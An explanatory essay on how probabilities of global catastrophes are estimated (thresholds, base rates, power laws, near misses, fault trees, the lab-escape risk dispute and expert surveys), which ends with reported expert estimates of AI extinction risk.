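# How to Assess Global Catastrophic Risk: Expert Estimates and the Charge of Opportunism

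## What is a global catastrophic risk, and what is the dispute about?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to humanity worldwide. The usual examples are large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and researchers have since added engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who study these hazards publish probabilities for them, occasionally alarming ones, and want governments to act on the figures. Critics respond that people who raise such alarms tend to gain money, influence or research funding by doing so, and that the public should therefore discount their warnings.

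*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a collection with chapters on most of these seemingly unrelated hazards, gives two reasons for studying them together. First, some of them cause harm in similar ways. An asteroid strike, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all put soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from the social breakdown that follows. Second, attention and money are scarce, and a society that considers one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public imagination and neglect a worse one.

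### Where the threshold lies

Bostrom and Cirkovic leave their definition loose on purpose. The harm must be serious and the scale global, and they pin this down only with examples. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion falls short. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes it. Anything in between is a matter of taste. By this standard global catastrophes are fairly common: the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. (The Taiping Rebellion was a civil war inside China, so the death toll seems to do most of the work in this definition and the word "global" rather little.)

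Others use a much higher threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at 10% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same fraction, defining a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Karger explains in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, which brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and asked both groups for probabilities.

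With some eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million deaths, eighty times the figure in the 2008 book. The Spanish flu killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, so it easily meets the 2008 threshold but not the tournament's. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but over decades rather than within the required five years. The choice of threshold therefore determines what historical evidence is available. The twentieth century alone had several catastrophes that meet the 2008 definition, while recorded history may contain none that meet the tournament's.

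Existential catastrophes are more severe still. The term covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining it as human extinction, but finds this both too broad and too narrow. Humanity will eventually die out whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species or moved to another planet. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out outcomes that might be nearly as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that permanently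 controls the whole world, or a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

Someone living a year after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent. If an existential catastrophe is defined by the value that humanity in fact goes on to lose, that person could not know whether one had happened. Greaves accepts this uncertainty and calls such a definition reasonable. She turns to definitions based on expected value, meaning the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, because of a different problem. If only the eventual loss counts, helping somebody across the road could itself be an existential catastrophe, by changing who is born later and so bringing about a permanent dictatorship a century on. Forecasting tournaments have good reason to ask about population, since the number of people alive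 in 2100 can in principle be counted and lost potential cannot. This tournament defined "extinction" as a population below 5,000.

### Why a probability needs a severity and a period

A statement such as "the risk of catastrophe is 5%" has no definite meaning until the speaker says how bad the event must be and by when it must happen. Seth Baum explained in a 2020 summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that the probability of a catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a chosen minimum severity, so an analyst has to estimate both how likely a nuclear war is and how bad it would be.

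In the tournament, the median estimates for extinction were three to nine times lower than those for catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The specialists' estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction, so someone could make the two groups look close together or far apart by choosing which question to cite.

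The period matters just as much, and here there is an exact way to convert. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the same every year and independent of what happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p)^100, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is whatever remains:

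1 − (1 − p)^100

For p = 0.1% this comes to 9.5%, and for p = 0.01% to 1.0%. The same method works for other periods:

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For a small annual risk, multiplying by the number of years gives nearly the right total. The result becomes less accurate as the risk or the number of years grows. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, whereas multiplying would give 100%.

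*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reverses the formula to convert a risk P over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 into an annual risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78). The specialists' 6% becomes roughly 0.08% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% becomes roughly 0.013%. Both annual figures sound safe to ignore, though they describe the same risks as the 6% and 1%.

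Two well-known estimates show how comparing percentages alone can mislead. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and a 2008 survey of specialists gave 19% for human extinction before 2100. The percentages are similar, as ÓhÉigeartaigh says, but the survey covered a narrower event over a shorter period, 92 years instead of 100. Its respondents were therefore, if anything, more pessimistic than Ord. At a constant rate, their figure comes to about 0.23% a year for extinction alone, compared with Ord's 0.18% for extinction and everything comparably bad.

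The constant rate is an assumption, and often a poor one. It suits asteroids, which are no more likely to arrive in one century than in the next. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that the risk from nuclear weapons will change as technology and fissile material spread. They judged that greenhouse gases posed no globally catastrophic risk for several decades but might do so over a longer span. A technology that nobody has built yet poses no risk this year and might pose most of its risk within a single decade. For hazards like these, an annual figure is an average, which would mislead a planner who took it as the risk for next year.

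Sometimes most of a disagreement about risk depends on the period the estimates cover. Karger describes a later project in which 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. Asked about the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The thousand-year question also included more outcomes, such as a fall of half or more in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing, so the longer period doesn't explain all of the convergence. Still, many of the sceptics evidently didn't think AI was basically safe, though a reader who saw only the figures for 2100 would have assumed they did.

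### Frequency and credence

In this literature, "probability" can mean either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is a count of events over a period, such as the number of asteroid impacts in some thousands of years. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a number. The two often match. If asteroids of some size have struck once per thousand years on average, with no trend, then a sensible person who knows nothing more will have a credence of 0.1% that one strikes next year. Bostrom and Cirkovic, who give this example, add that the inference holds whether the underlying process is truly random or merely chaotic.

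But the credence still depends on what people know. Either an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth this century or none is, and if none is, there has in one sense never been any danger. Astronomers can lower the probability by mapping orbits, without changing the path of any asteroid. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare this to an empty cave, where a traveller who can't tell whether a lion is inside may be right to stay out. They apply the same reasoning to particle colliders. Most experts think the true risk that a collider destroys the world is zero, but anyone less than certain of that still faces a subjective risk.

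An event that has never happened has a count of zero, but that is useless as an estimate of its probability, since every kind of disaster had a count of zero before it first occurred. (Five of the tournament's 157 forecasters nevertheless entered exactly zero for human extinction by 2100.) An analyst must instead either ask knowledgeable people for their credences or build a model that derives the probability from smaller events for which some data exist. Beard, Rowe and Fox have reviewed ten such methods in all. A model still requires judgement, because someone has to choose its inputs and decide whether it describes the world correctly.

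ÓhÉigeartaigh identifies three sources of difficulty. Some hazards are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some have no precedent, and some arise from several interacting trends. He concludes that researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have". Estimates are also hard to check. Weather forecasters learn by the next morning whether they were right, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) recommends that authors state how confident they are in a probability along with the probability itself. This would at least help readers distinguish a figure based on crater counts from one based on a poll of opinions.

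### The two positions

People who want policy to follow the estimates mostly concede all of this, but argue that the alternative is worse. Karger argues that officials who debate these hazards already rely on forecasts, their own or other people's, without stating them. Writing down a number gives others something to disagree with. He compares this to inflation, for which economists have surveyed forecasters since the 1960s. The legal scholar Richard Posner, in a chapter that Bostrom and Cirkovic summarise, shows how to infer an unstated estimate from a budget. If a government spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would cost $1 billion, it is acting roughly as though the annual risk were 1 in 1,000. The heuristic shows that a government can act on an implied estimate even when it declines to make one. But it is crude, because if $1 million buys every useful precaution, the low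 spending implies nothing about the risk.

Bostrom and Cirkovic also object that if governments attended only to risks with good statistics, they would ignore many of the largest. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even a slight reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, because the stakes are so high. Neither argument requires the estimates to be accurate. Karger says outright that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities reliably, and that the experts may be biased towards high probabilities.

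The sceptics argue that people have an incentive to warn of disaster, because warnings attract attention, which brings grants, donations, readers and votes. A company might also hope that fear of its own technology will lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. AI companies now face this accusation more than anyone. Because the forecast usually concerns a date decades away, someone who raises a false alarm is rewarded at once and suffers little for being wrong. The sceptics think the problem is worse when the estimate is a credence, because there are few data to limit how far a self-interested expert can exaggerate. They conclude that listeners should give such warnings little weight.

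The charge can hold even if nobody is lying, because people drift towards beliefs that suit them, and those who already fear a hazard are more likely to make a career of studying it. People can also make sincere errors that have nothing to do with gain. In another chapter of the 2008 collection, the sociologist James Hughes traces a recurring human attraction to visions of the end, and thinks that few people who consider such futures, including optimists, are immune to it.

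Some complaints that sound like the charge of opportunism are objections to the effects of warnings, and would apply even if everyone who issued a warning were disinterested and every estimate were correct. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from catastrophes already under way, particularly those that fall on marginalised and indigenous peoples. Others fear that people could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

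### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat three separate questions as one: how probable the catastrophe is, why the speaker warns of it, and what to do about it.

"They only say this to raise money, so there is no need for a law" goes from a motive to a policy without any argument that the event is improbable, which is the claim needed to connect them. "Specialists put the risk at 6%, so the government must act" also skips a step, because it leaves out whether the proposed action would work and what it would cost. Either conclusion may be true, but neither sentence gives a reason for it.

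Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An astronomer who wants a new telescope has a motive to exaggerate the danger from asteroids, but that motive doesn't change the chance of an impact. It might give people who can't check the orbits a reason to trust her less, which is a much weaker claim than that the danger is invented. People can also profit from playing down a risk, as when a company says its own product is safe. Opportunists and sincere people alike may propose sensible or ruinous measures.

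Each question also needs different evidence. Crater records, models and forecasters' track records bear on the probability. To judge motive, we can look at who pays the speaker, what they said before they had anything to gain, and what they have lost by giving the warning. Policy depends on prices and side effects, and partly on values, which forecasts can't settle. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about how bad premature extinction would be, and even about whether it would be bad.

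Baum observes that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and that estimating a probability is arguably worthwhile only when the number could change a decision. But few precautions are without a downside. Most of the measures people disagree about are expensive or restrict somebody, and for those it matters whether the annual risk is nearer 0.1% or 0.01%.

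## How is a probability worked out from past events and models?

The simplest method is to count past events. If an event has happened k times in n years and nothing relevant has changed, its base rate is k/n a year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), puts the average gap between influenza pandemics over the last century at 30 years. That gives a base rate of 3.3% a year, or a 29% chance of at least one pandemic in a decade.

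The figure is less certain than it looks because it rests on about four events (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). If pandemics occur randomly at a constant rate, four in a century would be unsurprising at any true rate between about 1% and 10% a year. The rate may also have changed. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites David Manheim's point that modern travel, megacities and factory farms may have made biological catastrophes more likely than history suggests.

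The geological record is much longer, but researchers have to interpret it. Existential-risk researchers often cite Decker's estimate of how frequent super-eruptions are, which is higher than most others and which many volcanologists consider pessimistic. For solar storms like the great storm of 1859, Love compared his own estimate with another researcher's and concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

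### When the count is zero

Nuclear deterrence has no failures to count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman dates the era of deterrence from 1955 and counts 66 years without a nuclear war.

An analyst who wants something more useful than a base rate of zero can ask how high the annual risk might be and still leave a reasonable chance of such a clean record. If the risk is p every year, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

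p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With n = 66 the bound is about 4.4% a year. At that rate a nuclear war within a century would be 99% likely, so the long peace rules out very little. It would take some 3,000 clean years to bring the bound down to 0.1%. (And no record kept by survivors can include their own extinction, which distorts the count further.)

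The bound is a ceiling. To get a best guess, people have to add an assumption about what they would have believed before they saw the record, which statisticians call a prior. Laplace's rule treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n years without a war, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, or 1.5%. Another standard prior, due to Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, and gives 0.7%. The two would converge with plenty of data, but with 66 years and no wars, the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of about two. This is why Beard and colleagues consider priors disproportionately important in this field. They think even the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from its place in its own history, has some use in choosing a prior.

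### From small events to large ones

Some hazards have produced many small disasters but no enormous one. An analyst can estimate the chance of an enormous one by fitting a curve to the small ones and extending it. The usual choice is a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly that chance falls as x grows. At α = 0.5, the chance becomes ten times smaller when x becomes a hundred times larger.

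Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied a power law to deaths from biological attacks. Take α = 0.5, as they did, and let the smallest attack kill one person. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. With one attack a year, that is also the annual probability. The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent α | Attacks that kill over 1,000 | Attacks that kill over 5 billion |
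|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3% | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 1 in 660,000 |

Changing α by 0.1 changes the middle column by a factor of two, which an analyst with a few dozen attacks to study could hardly detect. The same change alters the last column by a factor of nine. Errors too small to notice within the range of the data become very large when an analyst extends the curve far beyond that range.

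A power law with a low exponent has a heavy tail, so rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. At α = 0.5, the median attack kills four people. If an attack can kill at most eight billion people, the mean is about 179,000 deaths, and 99% of the expected deaths come from the one attack in a thousand that kills more than a million. A short record will probably contain no attack of that size, so its average is nearly useless as a guide to the expected harm.

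The analyst also has to choose the type of curve. Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Suppose that one pandemic in ten kills more than 10 million people. The chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million is then 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, with an exponential curve, but one in a hundred with a power law and α = 1. The data on smaller pandemics may not settle which curve is right, and either choice assumes that the process behind the small events also produces the large ones. That assumption may not hold for attacks, because one that killed billions would probably need a contagious agent, and most small attacks don't.

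### Near misses

A record with no catastrophes may still contain close calls. The risk analyst Gordon Woo argues for using them, and Beard and colleagues illustrate his point with asteroids. Suppose asteroids of some size strike once in 250 years on average, or 0.4% a year. There would be a 67% chance of seeing no strike in a century, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then set the rate too low. But suppose astronomers had also seen four such asteroids come close in that century, and knew from the geometry that one close approach in ten ends in a strike. They would estimate 0.4 strikes a century, or 0.4% a year, which matches the true rate.

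Nobody knows the equivalent fraction for nuclear crises. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to the toss of a coin that has so far always landed on tails, but that stood on its edge for a while during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. One such crisis in 66 years, with Kennedy's odds, gives a 0.5% to 0.8% chance of war a year. This range is far narrower than the 0 to 4.4% from the count alone, but only because it relies on Kennedy's guess.

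Some of Hellman's own fractions are each based on only two officers, which is a very small sample. The captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly gave orders in 1962 to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Since one of the two wanted to use the weapon, Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would have been used. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman initially estimates a 50% chance that the British general might have thought like the American, because one of the two generals did.

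It is also unclear which incidents to include. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts only the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. That gives one completed gap of 21 years, followed by 36 years without a third incident. The standard estimate of the mean gap is the total time divided by the number of completed gaps, or 57 years. An analyst who included lesser incidents would get a shorter mean gap, but would then have to give each incident a smaller chance of ending in war.

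A more basic disagreement is whether a near miss should raise the estimate at all. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes many points at which the Cuban missile crisis might have escalated, through incomplete information, missteps or subordinates who acted inappropriately, but treats it as arguable whether they reveal the failure rate, since none led to war. An incident is some evidence for a safeguard if it stopped because the safeguard worked as designed, but mostly evidence of luck if it stopped because a particular officer happened to be on board.

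### Chains of events

The near-miss calculation multiplies how often a crisis arises by how often a crisis ends in war. A chain does the same with more steps. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

An analyst can often estimate the probability of the early steps towards a catastrophe from data, even if the last step has never happened. Hellman's example is the Concorde that crashed in July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, so a simple count of crashes made it look like the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the remaining steps from data on leaks and fires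 in other aircraft.

Hellman applied the method to nuclear war in 2008, restricting himself to a crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives most of his inputs. He looked at three events that could have started a conflict: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. From these he took a rate of 6% a year for initiating events, and 33% for the chance that one leads to a major crisis (one of the three did). For the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon he allowed 10% to 50%. The remaining step, from first use to full-scale war, must also have been 10% to 50% to produce his published result:

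- low end: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year
- high end: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year

If this range is meant to express his uncertainty, it is too wide, because reaching either end requires both of the last two steps to be at the same extreme. But the inputs for the first two steps have no range, even though they rest on only three events.

Hellman describes the result as a lower bound because it includes only one way for deterrence to fail, and the total risk has to cover them all. If there were ten independent ways, each with a risk of 0.2% a year, the total would be about 2% a year. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) therefore says that a reliable analysis must include, at least in principle, every way the present situation could lead to the outcome. Nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Hellman's later chapter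 puts the whole risk at around 1% a year, which would mean a 57% chance of nuclear war over an 85-year life.

### One model, two answers

The worst disagreement that Beard and colleagues found is between two estimates based on the same short chain of events. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk from experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They multiplied the chance that somebody in the laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world.

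The probability of an infection comes from American records of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, had 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. The probability that an infection then spreads, 5% to 60%, comes from simple epidemic models. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of an infection that spreads.

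Fouchier, who did such experiments in Rotterdam, kept the model and changed the inputs. His result was between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion for each person working there for a year. For his staff of ten the higher figure comes to one pandemic in 33 billion years, and he noted that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. Per laboratory-year, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, and it is possible to say exactly where this comes from:

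| What Fouchier changed | Estimate divided by |
|---|---|
| Counted only infections with viruses: none, treated as "fewer than one", instead of four | 4 |
| Counted per person, with 10 staff instead of the average 34 per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, trained staff, work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | 5 |
| Treated staff shed less virus | 100 |
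| Quarantine after exposure | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 |

Together, the factors of 10, 100 and 100 contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier says that nobody has an exact number for the effect of the cabinets and training, and that he assumes a factor of at least 10. For quarantine, he assumes that an infected worker would meet one person or nobody, while an ordinary adult would meet about a hundred.

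In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Treating no infections in n laboratory-years as "fewer than one" gives an upper bound of 1/n, but a true rate of 1/n would produce no infections 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is 3/n. The 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other safety levels, so the number for level 3 alone must be smaller and the true rate higher. This is acceptable in a minimum estimate, which is how Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the figure, but it undermines Fouchier's maximum. They called his factors for the cabinets and quarantine arbitrary, and thought a 5- to 8-fold reduction in virus shed was more realistic than a 100-fold one. Many of the workers in the American records had also been vaccinated or treated, so dividing by the benefit of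 vaccines and drugs counted that benefit twice.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of prompt treatment and quarantine as though each could fail separately. Both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so they fail together if nobody does. If we ignore any effect the vaccine still has, the chance that an unnoticed infection will spread goes back to between 2.5% and 30%, even with Fouchier's allowance for a less transmissible virus. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the average chance across all infections is at least 0.25% to 3%, a thousand times his figure. Unnoticed exposures are plausible, since a review that Lipsitch and Inglesby quote found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

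Fouchier's chain also leaves out some routes of escape. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control, staff sent live material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Safety cabinets in the first laboratory do not protect people in the second. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) argues that human error is mostly independent of the pathogen and the safety level, while most of Fouchier's discussion is about mechanical systems. If the risk of a pandemic from such a mistake were only one in a billion a year, it would still be more than thirty times his total for the laboratory, and an estimate that small almost certainly leaves out some larger risk.

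The higher estimate has faults too. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that it might be too high for a laboratory with extra containment and vaccinated staff, and too low for countries with looser standards. Their second set of records, from a US government institute, shows 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred full-time years. The first set, divided by the number of people with access, gives one per 17,500 person-years. The rates differ 170-fold, and Lipsitch and Inglesby suggest that people with access vary greatly in how much time they spend inside the laboratory. They also made a multiplication error in estimating the possible deaths. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) raised the lower figure from 2 million to 20 million.

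Still, the errors differ greatly in size. Dividing Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate by a thousand would leave it thousands of times higher than Fouchier's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, multiplied a 0.03% chance of an infection that reaches the community by a 10% chance that it spreads worldwide. The result, 0.003%, is also far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

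### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers designed fault trees for failures that can happen in several ways. The analyst writes the failure at the top and its possible causes beneath it, then breaks down each cause in the same way until the events are simple enough to be given probabilities. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an "or" gate joins events that can each cause it alone. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, the combined probability is a × b at an "and" gate and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) at an "or" gate.

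In an invented example of a war that starts by mistake, there is a 10% chance each year of a serious false alarm, and a 1% chance that officers would believe one. There is also a 0.05% chance each year that a commander attacks without authority. The "and" gate multiplies the two alarm figures (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%), and the "or" gate adds the 0.05%, for a total of 0.15% a year.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later extended the tree to all the important kinds of nuclear war between any of the relevant states, but didn't estimate the total risk, which may have been wise. A tree can be useful without that estimate because it shows which event a precaution would have to prevent. Hellman makes the same point about Concorde, whose tyres deserved attention whatever the overall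 risk of a crash.

The weakness of the example is that false alarms and the readiness to believe them both increase in a crisis. A Bayesian network can represent this. Each event or condition is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year:

| | Crisis year | Calm year | Average |
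|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarm | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| Officers would believe it | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance of an alarm that officers believe is now

0.1 × 0.28 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.19%

or nearly twice what the tree gave. Assuming independence can also make a total too high. If two radar stations report the same flock of birds, an analyst who adds their alarm rates counts one false alarm twice.

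A network also makes it easier to use near misses, because its probabilities can be updated. Someone who learns only that there has been a false alarm this year should raise the probability of a crisis year from 10% to 28%, by Bayes' rule, and every other figure in the network changes accordingly. But a network needs many inputs, because the analyst must supply a probability for every combination of causes, and with little evidence most of these will be guesses. Researchers have used networks for floods in China, among other disasters, but Beard and colleagues found none applied directly to existential risk.

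### How reviewers rate the methods

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that none of the high estimates of extinction risk then circulating came from a rigorous method. They compared seven approaches, ranging from asking people to Bayesian networks and computer-intensive modelling of possible worlds, on criteria including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields.

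One of the seven, evidential reasoning, lets an assessor leave part of the probability uncommitted. Given evidence that humans adapt well, for example, an assessor might assign 30% to humanity surviving the next thousand years, 10% to it not surviving, and the other 60% to neither. The assessor then combines these judgements across many pieces of evidence. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using several methods together, and proposed showing all the results to a panel before asking its members for an overall figure. Beard and colleagues agree with most of this advice, but fear that the last step would blur the differences that make the methods valuable and would cost small teams too much.

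Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour measures how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty measures how well it handles doubt, including whether it lets analysts say how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results help people set priorities and choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
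|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
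| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These are informal judgements, and the reviewers were unsure of several. Base rates, power laws and chains all belong in the second row. Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases, such as climate models or models of pandemic influenza, scored best. Even in these models, which were built for other purposes, catastrophes appear only as outliers, and specialists disagree about whether to take the outliers seriously or dismiss them as model failures.

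In his reply, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum points out that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to be rated badly on accessibility, so the easy methods give poorer results. The table mostly supports this, although weighted opinions are rated as both difficult and poor. He adds that officials are often less interested in the number than in what they can learn from the analysis behind it. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but think researchers could easily do better on both counts. For example, their original review notes that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those who publish personal estimates mention having had any.

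The review also looked at how researchers arrived at their figures. Of 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source on artificial intelligence, even a fault tree for artificial superintelligence by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy.

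## How is expert opinion turned into a probability?

The simplest way to get a probability for an event with no precedent is to ask somebody who knows the subject. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger thought current risks were low, and that his 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards. If he also thought there was an even chance of good safeguards, and that they would remove the danger, his overall figure would be nearer 5%.

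Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, told the BBC the same week that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". These statements are compatible because people can hold a degree of belief without having a method for reaching it. But Hinton would presumably have found 5% or 20% not unreasonable either, so his agreement is some evidence that 10% isn't absurd but very little evidence that it is a better estimate than nearby figures.

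Other people close to the work give quite different figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of the large AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors, all at the same university, said 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence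 very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

Some experts prefer to describe risk in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader may take that to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither can later show that Christiano was wrong.

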